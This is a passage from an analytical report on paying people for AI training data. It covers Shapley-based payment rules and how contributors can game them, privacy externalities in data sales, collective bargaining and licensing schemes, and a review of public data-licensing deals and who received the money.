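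Agarwal and colleagues discovered this weakness while designing their marketplace, and they added a discount for similar data. They measure the similarity of each pair of datasets on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. They then multiply each contributor's Shapley value by

e^(−λ × total similarity to all other datasets)

where λ sets the strength of the discount. They prove that λ = ln 2 is enough to make copying unprofitable, apart from a small estimation error. At that setting, each identical dataset on offer halves the payment for all the others. The table compares this rule with the plain Shapley value and with Data Banzhaf:

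| | Shapley | Shapley with discount | Data Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's pay if both owners are honest | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| A's total pay after submitting a copy | 66.7 | 16.7 | 50 |
| B's pay after A submits a copy | 33.3 | 8.3 | 25 |
| Left unpaid if both owners are honest | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The discount removes the reward for copying, but it also cuts the pay of honest owners whose data happen to be alike. A and B lose half their money this way, and the loss grows quickly with the number of similar owners. Ten honest owners with identical data would each get 10 under the plain Shapley value. With the discount, each gets 10/2⁹, or about 0.02, so together they receive about 0.2 of the 100. Even weak similarity can greatly reduce pay when there are many owners. If a hundred writers each had a similarity of 0.1 to every other, the discount would cut their pay by a factor of more than 900. The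 rule also gives A a way to harm B, since A's copy costs A 8.3 and B 16.7.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that if sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out the whole budget and resist copying, so the developer cannot solve this by handing out the unpaid money. If A's copy cannot be told apart from an honest third owner's data, a rule that pays equal contributions equally and spends the whole budget has to give A two thirds of it.

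Other rules give less weight to small sets of contributors, where a copy is most likely to be added before the original. Data Banzhaf does this, and *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) derives a "Robust Shapley value" on the same principle. In the table, A gains nothing from a copy under Banzhaf. But if the developer scaled the amounts up to spend the full 100, A would again receive 66.7.

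A contributor can also cheat without copying data, by splitting it between accounts. Suppose a model needs both clinic A's scans and clinic B's test results, and is worth 100 with both and nothing with only one. Each clinic gets 50. If A divides its scans between two accounts, and the model needs both halves, all three accounts are indispensable and get 33.3 each, so A again collects 66.7. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses this case to prove that no rule can pay every account its exact Shapley value and also ensure that nobody gains by opening more accounts.

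They also simulated a market with eight providers, each with 60 examples. Splitting its data among three accounts raised a provider's pay to 1.60 times its honest Shapley pay, and adding duplicates as well raised it to 1.74 times. Their remedy is to group nearly identical items and value each group as a single contributor. This cut the duplicators' pay to 0.96 times the honest amount. Providers who split their data without copying it still earned 1.61 times the honest amount, because their pieces were not similar enough to be grouped.

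Grouping can also fail by merging unrelated items. When the simulation did this at a rate of 40% and the accounts in each group shared its value equally, the cheats earned 2.46 times their honest pay, more than with no defence. Sharing it according to the number of original items each account supplied reduced the damage. The right similarity threshold also depends on the material. For photographs, the defence worked if items had to be at least 90% similar to count as the same. For news text, it worked at thresholds up to 90% but failed at 95% or more.

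A marketplace has to know who owns each account to stop contributors from splitting one account into several. A developer can check the identities of a few hundred publishers, but it would struggle to check millions of people who post online.

### Whether high scores identify useful data

Contribution scores can be a poor guide to which data to buy, because they don't show how much one producer's data overlaps with another's. Suppose three writers supply text for a model, and the model's score is the percentage of three subjects (law, medicine and cooking) that the text covers. If each writer covers a different subject, each has a Shapley value of 33.3. The values are the same if the first two writers both cover law and medicine and the third covers cooking. A developer who can afford only two writers would reach 66.7 with any pair in the first case. In the second case, the first two writers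 would reach only 66.7 together, while the third writer and either of the others would reach 100.

This example is adapted from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, who prove that the problem is general. For any list of Shapley values and any two different datasets, there are two utility functions that both produce those values, one making the first dataset better and the other making the second better. Someone who knows only the scores therefore can't be sure of doing better than guessing when choosing between the datasets.

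The theorem allows any utility function, but real models may behave more regularly. To test this, Wang, Yang and colleagues selected data by Shapley value and compared the results with 50,000 random selections of each size. On clean datasets, the selected data did slightly better or worse than the average random selection and much worse than the best one. When they mislabeled many examples, selection by score matched or beat the best random selection. They also prove that the method is optimal for separating good data from bad if replacing a bad example with a good one never makes the model worse. The scores are better at finding errors than at choosing among sound contributions, which fits Ghorbani and Zou's success in finding mislabeled examples.

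Defenders of the Shapley value reply that dividing credit is a different task from choosing data. According to Sim and colleagues, compensation requires fair shares of a sum, while selection usually requires only a ranking. In the second case above, equal pay seems fair, because the first two writers supplied the same two subjects and only the third supplied the remaining one. In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) accept that choosing the highest scores can produce duplicates or examples from only one class, but they still regard the scores as equitable. Their method, NASH, calculates a separate Shapley value for each validation question and gives less and less credit for further help with questions that the chosen data already cover. In their experiments, this made the scores much more useful for selection.

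The reply works for money a developer has already decided to share. It is weaker if payments are also meant to encourage people to produce data the model lacks, which is one of the main arguments for paying by contribution. A writer who earns 33.3 cannot tell from that number whether the developer needs more of the same work or already has too much.

### Tests against retraining in language models

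The most direct way to test a contribution score is to remove the data, retrain the model and see what changes. But retraining once shows little about a single example, because chance differences between runs can hide its effect.

Two tests on language models instead removed several high-scoring examples at once. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in the training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada. It then removed the ten highest-scoring examples for each planted fact and retrained the model, which repeated the falsehoods less often than when the examples were chosen with simpler methods. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) removed between 20 and 100 high-scoring texts, at most 0.6% of the training set, and retrained from scratch. The model became worse at predicting the passages used to score the texts, and the decline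 was larger than with three rival methods, but the test covered only four passages.

These results show that the methods can find influential examples. A payment scheme would also have to score thousands of ordinary texts, and removing the top ten examples doesn't test those scores. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses made-up facts whose only possible sources are the documents that state them, so researchers know which documents a method should find. This test also provides little evidence about the scores of ordinary texts.

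Retraining results are noisy, so a low correlation with them may be partly due to that noise. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses a formula to adjust the measured correlation for it, and tests the formula by taking reference scores from one group of seeds and making its estimates from a separate group. For very large models, researchers often have to replace retraining with a test that takes less compute. With a 70-billion-parameter model, *LoRIF* (2026) had another language model rate how relevant the top-scoring training example was to each of 1,000 queries. The ratings averaged 2.91 out of 5. Relevance ratings are useful for inspecting the data, but they don't measure how much an example changed the model.

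### Scores for whole sources

Scores should be more reliable for a publisher's archive than for a single article. Removing an archive has a larger effect, which is easier to distinguish from chance. Random errors also tend to cancel when article scores are combined. If the errors in 10,000 article scores were independent, the error in their average would be 100 times smaller than the error in a single score.

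Adding up the article scores can still give the wrong answer, because an article's contribution can depend on which other articles are included. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of data in two pairs, where the model succeeds if and only if it has at least one group from each pair. Every group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so any two groups total 1/2, even if they come from the same pair and achieve nothing together. In retraining tests on a task with twelve groups, direct predictions for whole subsets had a correlation of 0.164 with the actual results, compared with 0.031 for summed scores. Both correlations are low, and they come from only two seeds.

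Zeng and colleagues also say that adding up item scores is an unreliable way to value a dataset. They use their own dataset scores as a ranking for one task and do not expect them to work as absolute prices for other tasks or models. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) adds that a broad category can hide opposite effects, so an archive with an average score near zero may contain both very helpful and harmful material.

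Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, found that scoring contributors brought 1.3 to 5.3 times as much improvement as scoring individual items when the errors in single items were hard to detect. The advantage grew as the errors became subtler. But they used small datasets and did not test language models. Their scores also include a contributor's reputation and whether anyone has verified the data, so the scores measure quality more than contribution.

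The best evidence for scoring whole groups still comes from the STRIDE study, whose method predicted the results of training on subsets of the data better than earlier methods did. Together, these studies support scoring a source as a unit and checking the score by removing the whole source. They give much less support to paying for individual posts or pictures.

### What scores reveal about people

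Contributors need to see their scores to check their pay, but the scores can expose private information. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026) explain in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* that a score can reveal that a developer used someone's record, or that the record is rare. If a hospital published a score for every patient in a study, an unusually high score might reveal which patient has a rare disease.

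Differential privacy, the standard protection, works poorly here because it hides the difference that one person's record makes, which is what a contribution score measures. Fu and colleagues found that adding enough noise to protect people often destroys the ranking. Only one of the families of methods they compared, a restricted nearest-neighbour method, had a limit on how much one record could change the scores that stayed the same for every dataset.

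The developer could tell each owner only their own score. This exposes less, but each score still depends on other people's data. In the example with A and B, an owner whose score falls from 100 to 50 can guess that somebody else has submitted the same material. Repeated requests for scores would reveal more.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Each of these tests examines only part of the problem, so none shows whether a complete payment scheme would work. A better experiment would start with about twenty real sources, such as publishers and specialist websites, and fix the payment rule in advance. Researchers would train a language model once on all of them, score the sources and calculate what each should receive. They would then retrain on 256 random combinations of the sources with ten seeds each, or 2,560 runs. Five of the seeds would establish what each combination is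 worth. The other five would show how closely repeated retraining reproduces those values, which limits how accurate any score can appear.

The researchers would repeat the calculation with two validation sets, one chosen by the developer and the other by the sources. They could use the same joining orders for both to separate the effect of the questions from sampling error, as *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) does when it compares performance measures. Some sources would secretly submit copies or split their data between accounts, while others would honestly supply similar material.

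The scheme would pass if each honest source's payment came within, say, 10% of the amount calculated from retraining, with either validation set, and if sources could not earn more by cheating. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show whether the errors grow or shrink as models get larger. The experiment should also include a flat rate per word for comparison, because a developer would have no reason to calculate the scores if the flat rate came equally close to the retrained results.

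## Whether people sell data too cheaply, and whether bargaining together would help

Even a reliable contribution score determines only how a payment is divided among data producers. The size of the payment depends on what they will accept, and many accept very little, handing over their contacts or browsing records for a free service or a small discount. They may not mind sharing this data, in which case low prices are no cause for concern. But they may instead see little point in refusing because other people's data have already revealed the same things about them, and then the price understates what they lose.

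### How one sale lowers the price of the next

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, build a model around the second explanation. They define the *leaked information* about a person as the fall in a platform's average squared error when it uses the data it has bought to predict something about her. A person i loses v_i dollars for each unit of information that leaks about her, whoever's data it came from. She will sell for:

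p_i = v_i × [leaked information if i sells − leaked information if i refuses]

The price compensates a seller only for what her own sale adds to what other people's data already reveal about her, as in the model of Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan. But in this model, people differ in how much they value their privacy.

Suppose Anna and Beth are twins, and each can sell the result of a health test. The trait it measures has a variance of 1, and so does the test's error. The squared correlation between the twins' traits is 0.8. The platform gains $100 from each unit of leaked information, and each twin loses $120. The model then gives these results:

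| | Only Anna sells | Both sell |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked information about Anna | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Leaked information about Beth | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| Total payment | $60 | $54 |
| Platform's gain before payment | $90 | $125 |
| Twins' combined loss of privacy | $108 | $150 |

The platform pays less for both results than for one. Once Beth sells, Anna's result reveals little more about Anna, so Anna accepts $27 instead of $60, and the same is true of Beth. The $27 price understates each twin's loss of privacy, which she values at $75. The sale lowers total welfare by $25, because the twins lose more than the platform gains. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, in general, an extra seller never raises the price that the others can demand.

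The result depends on what each twin expects the other to do. Anna wants $60 if she thinks Beth will refuse. At any price between $27 and $60 each, it is stable for both to sell and also stable for both to refuse. The model assumes the platform gets the outcome it prefers.

Low prices do not always mean that people share too much. If each twin lost only $80 per unit, she would sell for $18 and lose $50 of privacy, so both would still be worse off. But the platform would gain $125 against their combined loss of $100, so stopping the sale would forgo a net gain of $25. The twins' complaint would then be about how the platform divides the gain.

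### When closing the market would help

In the model, people sell their data if they value a unit of privacy less than the platform does. This does little harm unless the data reveal things about other people who value privacy much more. Acemoglu and colleagues show that closing the market raises total welfare if the net harm to those people exceeds the greatest possible benefit from the sellers' data.

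One of their examples has two communities of ten people each. Members of the first value a unit of privacy at $90, and the platform values it at $100. The correlation between any two members of the same community is 0.05. Suppose the correlation between members of different communities is 0.1. The first community can generate a net gain of at most $51, while its sales reduce the privacy of each member of the second by about 0.04 units. If the second community's members value a unit at more than about $225, closing the market raises total welfare, even though each person's data reveal very little about anyone else.

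Closing the market also prevents useful sales. A tax on each harmful sale would be better in theory, but the government would have to know how much each person minds losing privacy and how people's data are related. A uniform tax requires less information but may block the wrong sales.

More competition may not help either. When two platforms compete, some people may join the smaller one to avoid being predicted from others' data, and everyone then loses the benefit of using the same service. In *Competing Data Intermediaries*, Ichihashi (2019) finds that competing intermediaries may still offer people little for their data. Because data are nonrival, people offered good pay would sell the same data to several intermediaries, and competition to resell it would lower the resale price.

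Regulators could instead limit resale. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) studies platforms that serve a user and sell her data to a third party. A ban on such sales is best for her only if every platform can cover its costs without them. If some can't, she does better under a rule that makes platforms add a minimum amount of noise to the data, because a ban would drive those platforms out. She does better still if the ban applies only to the platforms that can afford it. *Privacy for Sale* (Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp, 2026) finds that it also matters whether the customers who most want a seller's product also most dislike having their data used.

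### Removing correlations before the sale

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a way to keep the market open while protecting people who refuse. Everyone gives their data to a trusted mediator, which transforms the data before passing them on. If S is the list of everyone's data and Σ is the table of variances and correlations between their traits, the mediator computes:

S̃ = Σ⁻¹ S

It then gives the platform only the entries for people who agreed to sell. If Anna sells and Beth refuses, the platform receives a multiple of Anna's result minus 0.89 times Beth's. This figure is uncorrelated with Beth's trait, so it reveals nothing about her. Anonymising the data would hide Anna's identity but still reveal information about Beth.

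The paper states that the platform still learns as much as before about the people who sell. This is true if everyone sells, but if only Anna does, the transformed figure leaks just 0.02 units about her instead of 0.5, because most of what predicts Anna also predicts Beth. The platform would pay almost nothing for it. The paper's guarantee that the scheme never lowers total welfare relies on the same statement, so the guarantee is doubtful for people whose data are closely related.

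Beth must also give her result to the mediator to keep it from the platform. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme fails if people do not trust the mediator. They suggest that a practical version might remove only the correlations between broad groups. For pictures, the same idea would mean removing from a licensed illustration whatever it shares with the work of illustrators who refused, which could be most of what the developer wanted.

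### Informed consent and replaceable data

Better information would not solve the problem if people already choose sensibly. In *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities*, Choi, Jeon and Kim (2019) assume that consumers understand exactly what they agree to when they use a website, but still find that the website can collect too much data, because its users' data also reveal things about people who don't use it.

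Choi and colleagues give the example of genetic tests, citing Erlich and colleagues' finding that testing 2% of a population is enough to identify nearly everyone else. Refusing to share data can also reveal something about a person. If careful drivers let their insurer track them in return for a discount, the insurer may conclude that the remaining drivers are less careful and charge them more.

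A law that requires consent may change little, because a website can offer a discount to those who agree. Choi and colleagues find that requiring the same price for everyone, whether or not they consent, helps. If sharing data strongly affects other people, the law may also have to ban the collection of some kinds of data.

Ichihashi (2021), in *The Economics of Data Externalities*, works out the extreme cases for people who would all be harmed if a firm obtained their information. The firm can buy all the data for nothing if each person's data add nothing to what the others' data reveal, but it must compensate each person for her entire loss if the data are useless unless everyone's are included. When collection benefits people, redundant data help them instead, because the firm cannot charge anyone for being included.

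Bargaining together might work because one person's data can often be replaced with another's. If a group sells either all its members' data or none of it, the buyer can't turn down one member and use another's data instead.

### What the experiments can show

A researcher could tell the two explanations apart only by changing what others disclose and seeing whether a person's asking price changes, but most of the evidence comes from experiments that change something else.

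The best-known study, *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017), involved 3,108 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who each received $100 in bitcoin and had to choose a digital wallet. The researchers offered some of them a free pizza in return for their friends' email addresses. The offer made students more willing to share the addresses, including those who said they cared about privacy. The World Economic Forum's *Would you give up your friend's privacy for pizza?* (2017) quotes Athey's conclusion that people generally won't take "even very small actions to preserve their privacy".

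The students' choice of wallet was also easy to influence. The researchers listed the wallets' features in random order, and this small inconvenience affected how well students protected their privacy. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, reports that reassuring but irrelevant information also made people more willing to give up their data.

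Bergemann and colleagues suggest that data externalities could explain why such small incentives work. The MIT experiment does not test this, because it did not vary how much other people had already revealed about each student. Students also got the pizza in exchange for their friends' details, so the experiment shows how readily people give away someone else's privacy, not what they would charge for their own. The wallet results suggest a third explanation, that people give privacy little thought when they choose. Someone whose choice depends on the order of a list may not have a settled price for privacy.

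Aridor, Che and Salz (2020) studied what happened when refusing to be tracked online became easier. They used records from a firm that tracks visitors to online travel agencies and compared sites affected by the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation with similar sites elsewhere. After the law took effect in 2018, the number of consumers the firm could observe fell by about 12.5%, so some people do mind being tracked and will refuse when they easily can.

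The study does not show whether the other consumers did not mind, thought refusal was pointless, or clicked the easiest button. It did find that one person's choice affects what a firm learns about others. The consumers who remained could be tracked for longer, probably because some people who used to delete their tracking files now opted out instead. Those deletions had made one visitor look like several, so the firm had clearer records of everyone else once these people opted out.

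In newer experiments, participants are told that their data affect others. *Keep them out of It!* is a large online experiment in which selling personal data could expose other people to personalised prices. Participants were less willing to sell when the probability of this was 50% or 100% than when it was zero. People therefore take some account of the harm to others, at least when someone points it out. The researchers suggest that consent forms warn people about this harm, according to King's College London's *People less willing to share personal data when it risks others privacy*. The experiment did not vary what others had already disclosed about the seller, so it can't show whether earlier disclosures lower a person's price.

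Two other studies examine whether people object to someone else profiting from their data. In an experiment in *Paying with your personal data*, by Rockenbach and colleagues, participants could contribute personal information to a shared pool that benefited them all. In some versions, a "big player" who contributed no information also profited from the pool, but this made little difference to what people provided. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* (Wu, 2025) examines what happens when the first buyer can resell the data. The results challenge theories that treat privacy only as a wish for secrecy, since people also care about what later buyers do.

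None of these studies shows whether people sell their data cheaply because they don't mind sharing it or because others have already revealed it. A better test would offer to buy information that a relative could also reveal, after randomly telling some people that the relative had already sold and others that the relative had refused. If people don't mind sharing, both groups would ask for the same small sum. In the twins' example, Acemoglu and colleagues' model predicts that people would ask for $27 if their twin had sold and $60 if their twin had refused.

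### What a group could demand

People who bargain together can threaten to withdraw all their data at once. Of the three writers A, B and C, neither A nor B can demand anything alone, because their texts are nearly the same. But if both withdraw, the score falls from 100 to 40. If each point is worth $1, a developer would pay up to $60 for the two texts together. If the developer and the pair split this gain equally, the developer keeps $30 and A and B get $15 each.

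The hundred coffee drinkers in the social data model gain more from bargaining together. When the intermediary approaches them separately, it pays them $0.0037 in total for data whose sale costs them $12.62. A union could refuse anything less than $12.62, and the sale would still be worthwhile because the seller gains $24.75. If the union and the buyer split the remaining $12.13 evenly, the union would receive about $18.69, or nearly 19 cents per person. Each member would end up about 6 cents better off than if nobody had shared data.

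A union could also make a useful sale possible. The hundred patients whose judgements share an error would each gain about 7 cents from pooling their data, but no deal happens because each would gain even more by refusing while the others sell. A union could sell either everyone's data or no one's, so that no patient could refuse and still benefit from the others' data. All of them would then prefer to sell, even without payment.

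These calculations assume that everyone joins. Suppose some of the coffee drinkers stay outside the union and sell anyway. The union can then charge no more than the profit the seller would lose without its members' signals:

| Members | Outsiders who sell | Most the seller would pay the union |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | $24.75 |
| 99 | 1 | $12.25 |
| 90 | 10 | $2.03 |
| 50 | 50 | $0.24 |

A single outsider halves the union's bargaining power, because everyone in this example has the same taste. The union would lose less power if outsiders could not supply the same data. A small union of medical publishers might therefore get more than a very large union of people who write ordinary web pages.

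### Keeping a union together

The developer can also tempt members to leave. If A and B's union asks for $30, the developer can privately offer A $20. A gets $5 more than an equal share of the $30, the developer saves $10, and B gets nothing. B may expect this and accept even less than $20. A union can protect itself by having members transfer to it the right to license their work, so that they can't sell separately. Recruits may hesitate to do this before they know whether others will join, but the contract could be written to take effect only once enough people have signed.

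Members must also agree on how to divide the money. Suppose all three writers form a union and get $50 by splitting the gain equally with the developer. Equal shares of $16.67 would be simple, but they would drive away C, whose work is the most distinctive. C could get $20 by bargaining alone over the $40 that C's text adds. A and B could also leave as a pair and get $30. The only division that keeps both C and the pair from leaving is $20 for C and $30 for A and B together. If A and B split their $30 equally, all three writers receive exactly half their Shapley values.

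In their paper on data deals, Jia and colleagues propose temporary unions of data owners, each formed around a buyer's task. A marketplace would test samples from many small sources on small models, predict which combination would help most, and bring those owners together to bargain. This would spare small producers the work of finding a buyer. But the best combination is likely to include only one of several similar sources, and the buyer could threaten to use the ones left out instead.

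The EU's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, recognises data cooperatives and bars data intermediaries from using the data they handle for their own purposes. Competition law can be an obstacle to joint bargaining, because independent sellers who agree on a price may be forming a cartel. Governments can make exceptions, as Australia did in 2021 when it allowed news publishers to bargain jointly with large platforms.

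A strong union could also ask for too much. If it demanded more than $24.75 for the coffee drinkers' data, the sale would not happen and both sides would lose what they would have gained. The risk grows when a developer needs data from several unions and each tries to claim most of the value. A tribunal could set the price if the parties failed to agree.

### Collecting societies and compulsory licences

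A *collecting society* licenses many owners' works as a single catalogue and divides the income among them. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets member states extend a society's licence to similar owners who have not joined, as long as they can opt out. This removes much of the problem of outsiders without forcing anyone to take part. Spain's government proposed such licences for AI training in late 2024 but withdrew the plan in January 2025 after many creators objected, some because they did not want a society to license their work without their permission.

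A *compulsory licence* goes further by letting developers use work without permission if they pay a rate set by law or by an official body. American law has long allowed musicians to record a new version of a released song on these terms. In December 2025 a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a similar system for AI. Developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, and would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute it to the owners.

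Under this system, a developer cannot avoid payment by finding a cheaper outsider, and no owner can block a useful model by refusing to license data. But the right to refuse may matter more to an illustrator than a small royalty. Officials would also have to choose the rate with little evidence of what the data are worth. In the coffee example, any total payment between $12.62 and $24.75 would leave both sides better off, but officials would not know these limits.

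### Levies and dividends

A *levy* charges the developer without tracing individual works. Germany introduced one on recording equipment in 1965 because nobody could record which songs people copied at home. In 2023, the law professor Martin Senftleben proposed that AI companies pay a levy on systems that produce literary and artistic work. The money would go to collecting societies' social and cultural funds. A fund for artists would not help people whose forum posts or health records helped train a model.

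A *data dividend* would instead pay everyone the same amount. Governor Gavin Newsom suggested one for California in 2019, and supporters often point to Alaska, which pays its residents an annual dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The payments would be small if the money came only from a modest levy. A 2% levy on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $2 billion, or about $6 a year for each of 340 million Americans.

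A dividend pays everyone the same amount, so it needs no contribution scores and also reaches people whose data others have revealed. But equal payments give nobody an incentive to produce better data, and a person who lost a great deal of privacy receives no more than one who lost none. A dividend is better suited to sharing the proceeds of existing data than to paying for new work.

### Paying people whose data were not sold

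Another approach is to pay people according to how much a sale reveals about them, whether or not they sold anything. It builds on what Cong and colleagues call privacy compensation, in which a broker adds noise to the data and pays the owners more when it adds less noise. *Unlocking the Value of Privacy* (Niu and colleagues, 2018) extends this to correlated records. When a buyer requests a statistic, the method measures what the answer reveals about each person, including what it reveals through other people's records. Someone can therefore be paid even if the broker did not use her record.

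Such a rule would make the platform pay the twins for all the privacy its purchase destroys. If each twin loses $120 per unit, Anna's result alone would cost $108 ($60 for Anna and $48 for Beth), and both results would cost $150. Both sums exceed what the platform would gain, so it would buy nothing. If each twin loses $80 per unit, the platform would pay $100 for both results and make $25. In both cases, the sale would happen only if it raised total welfare.

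The broker would need to know how people's records are related and how much each person minds, which people would have a reason to exaggerate. Because nearly everyone's data are slightly correlated with nearly everyone else's, the broker would also need a minimum below which it paid nothing. Beth would receive compensation but could not stop the sale, whereas a union that included both twins could.

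## What buyers have paid for training data, and who received the money

The licence fees that developers pay for existing data go mostly to companies that hold other people's work. Two research groups have counted the public deals, and both conclude that few of them pay the people who produced the data. This is probably true of licences, but the counts have many gaps and are a poor guide to how much money producers have received in total.

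### Two counts of public deals

Jia and colleagues list 73 deals from 2016 to 2025. OpenAI is the buyer in 24 of them, and 26 involve news. For 57 deals, the price is secret. Fifteen deals have a public price but no mention of payment to contributors, and their prices total $677.3 million. Only six of the 73 include any mention of revenue sharing, and only one of those, the HarperCollins book licence, has a published figure. Jia and colleagues conclude that known payments to creators round to zero.

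The $677.3 million total includes all five years of News Corp's $250 million contract with OpenAI but only one year of Reddit's $60 million a year from Google. Counting one year of each contract would reduce the total to $477.3 million. The original total also leaves out most of what Reddit sold, since the same paper values Reddit's data licences up to early 2024 at $203 million. None of that money went to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

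The "zero" is also less certain than it sounds. The only public figure for creators is $2,500 for a single book, which can't usefully be compared with a total for 15 large contracts. Of the six deals with a revenue share, two are by the AI search companies Perplexity and ProRata, which pay the share to news publishers, who may not pass it on to their writers. But the 15 deals said to have no revenue share include four by the picture agency Shutterstock, worth at least $100 million together, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that Shutterstock's licences include a royalty fund. Producers have therefore received something, but nobody outside these companies can say how much.

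Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examine 24 major deals from 2020 to 2025 and write that seven pay the original creators, while the other 17 reward only intermediaries. Their table is less clear. It clearly shows creators getting nothing in about nine cases, and marks several others "unclear", "partial" or "variable". Some entries are not data deals. One is a free public dataset, another is the annual revenue of the satellite company Planet Labs, and a third is the purchase of 49% of the labelling company Scale AI for $14.3 billion, which went into the company and not to its labellers.

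The two papers also differ on some prices. For the academic publisher Wiley, one gives $44 million and the other $23 million. For Tempus, which sells anonymised patient records, the figures are $72.8 million and $200 million over three years. In each case, both figures may be right if they cover different contracts or periods, but the sources are mostly press reports and company filings, which seldom give the full terms.

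People with a commercial interest in data markets helped write both papers. Oala, co-first author of the count of 73 deals, works at Brickroad, which hosts the list online. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas work at Open Data Labs, which develops Vana, a network through which people pool and sell their own data. These ties are a reason to look closely at how the researchers classified unclear cases, but they don't make the counts wrong, and anyone can check the entries.

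### Prices by type of data

The table gives some of the prices that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected. The parties rarely explain how they set a price, so the last column is a judgement about which pricing approach each deal most resembles.

| Data | Price | What the producers receive | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp articles (OpenAI) | Over $250 million for five years | No share | Demand |
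| Reddit posts (Google) | About $60 million a year | No share | Demand |
| *New York Times* articles (Amazon) | $20–25 million a year | No share | Demand |
| *Le Monde* articles (OpenAI, Perplexity) | Secret | 25% to journalists | Pooled bargaining |
| HarperCollins books (Microsoft) | $5,000 a title | Half | Demand |
| Books in the Anthropic settlement | About $3,000 a title | A part, shared with publishers | Legal risk |
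| Independent music | €0.30–€2 a track | Some payment | Demand |
| Unpublished video | $1–$4 a minute | Some payment | Demand |
| Freepik pictures | 2–4 cents each | No share | Demand |
| Expert work through Mercor | Hourly pay plus a fee | The hourly pay | Cost |

No deal in either count pays people for what someone else's data revealed about them, so the fourth view has had no visible effect on prices. Tempus comes closest to the situation the social data model describes. It sells patients' records with the names removed, and the patients receive nothing.

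### News and forum licences

A news licence usually gives the developer access to an archive and new articles for a fixed number of years. The price depends on what the buyer needs and what the seller gives up. News Corp's deal, for example, is the only news licence in the count of 24 that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mark as exclusive, and they think exclusivity raised its price. Part of News Corp's payment is credit for using OpenAI's models. Credits are worth less than cash to a company that would not have bought the service, and they are hard for a publisher to share with its journalists.

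Free data hold these prices down. A developer can train on public collections such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, so a publisher can charge only for what its articles add to those collections. Owners of similar material also compete. The Reuters Institute reports that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. In that case, the second-largest newspaper may get nothing even if its reporting is nearly as useful, which is what leave-one-out values would predict.

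Legal risk probably accounts for part of the price as well, because a developer that buys a licence also avoids a possible lawsuit from the seller. The contracts do not list a separate sum for this, so an outsider can't tell how much of a $20 million fee pays for the articles themselves.

Receiving no share of the money means different things for different producers. News Corp paid its journalists salaries to write the articles and took the risk that nobody would read them, but the journalists were not paid for the articles' new use. Reddit's users received only a free place to talk. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this an implicit exchange, in which a platform offers a free service, gains rights over users' data through its terms of use, and later sells the data to a developer. Whether the service was fair compensation depends partly on whether users would have accepted those terms if they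 had known about the sale.

Salaried journalists at *Le Monde* receive 25% of its AI income, a share that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute to the strength of their union. If News Corp paid its journalists the same share of its OpenAI contract, entirely in cash, they would receive $12.5 million a year, or $2,500 each if divided among 5,000 people.

### Books, and the Anthropic settlement

HarperCollins is the clearest example of a publisher sharing licence money with producers, as its authors receive half of the $5,000 fee for each title. For an 80,000-word book, the fee is about 6 cents a word, or 29 times Kandpal and Raffel's deliberately low estimate of the cost of having the words typed again. But an author who spent 1,000 hours on the book would earn only $2.50 an hour from the licence, in addition to whatever the book earned from readers.

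The licence also limits how much of a book a model can reproduce word for word. This protects the book's ordinary sales, which makes it easier for an author to accept a price far below the cost of writing it.

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers over books it had copied from pirate libraries, and a court gave the settlement preliminary approval that September. The sum is more than twice the total that Jia and colleagues found for 15 licences. The settlement covers roughly 500,000 books at about $3,000 each. If an author and a publisher split that equally, the author would get $1,500 before legal fees, compared with $2,500 under the HarperCollins licence.

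The $3,000 per book is better compared with the damages Anthropic might have faced, because it is not a market price for training data. Anthropic also had to delete the pirated files, so it paid without acquiring any data, and the judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use. American courts can normally award between $750 and $30,000 for each work a company copies illegally, and up to $150,000 if the copying was deliberate. A settlement at four times the minimum shows what avoiding a trial was worth to Anthropic. It pays the same amount for every book, regardless of how much each added to the model.

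### Music, video and pictures

Developers pay much less per item for material they buy in bulk. Independent labels and musicians have licensed tracks to European music-generation companies for €0.30 to €2 each. SourceAudio, a music library, received $10 million over several years for access to millions of tracks, or less than $10 a track.

Video makers have sold unpublished footage to OpenAI and Meta for $1 to $4 a minute. These sales totaled about $5 million, which at those prices covers 1.25 to 5 million minutes. The footage would otherwise have earned nothing, so its makers could accept less than it cost to film. Freepik received about $6 million for 200 million pictures, or about 3 cents each.

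A book costs more than a picture partly because it contains much more material, and probably also because it is harder to replace. If one photographer refuses 3 cents for a picture of a beach, a stock library has thousands of other beach pictures. The theory of social data predicts very low prices in such a market. These prices do not prove the theory, however, because a single picture would be worth little to a developer even if no others resembled it.

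### Paying experts to produce new data

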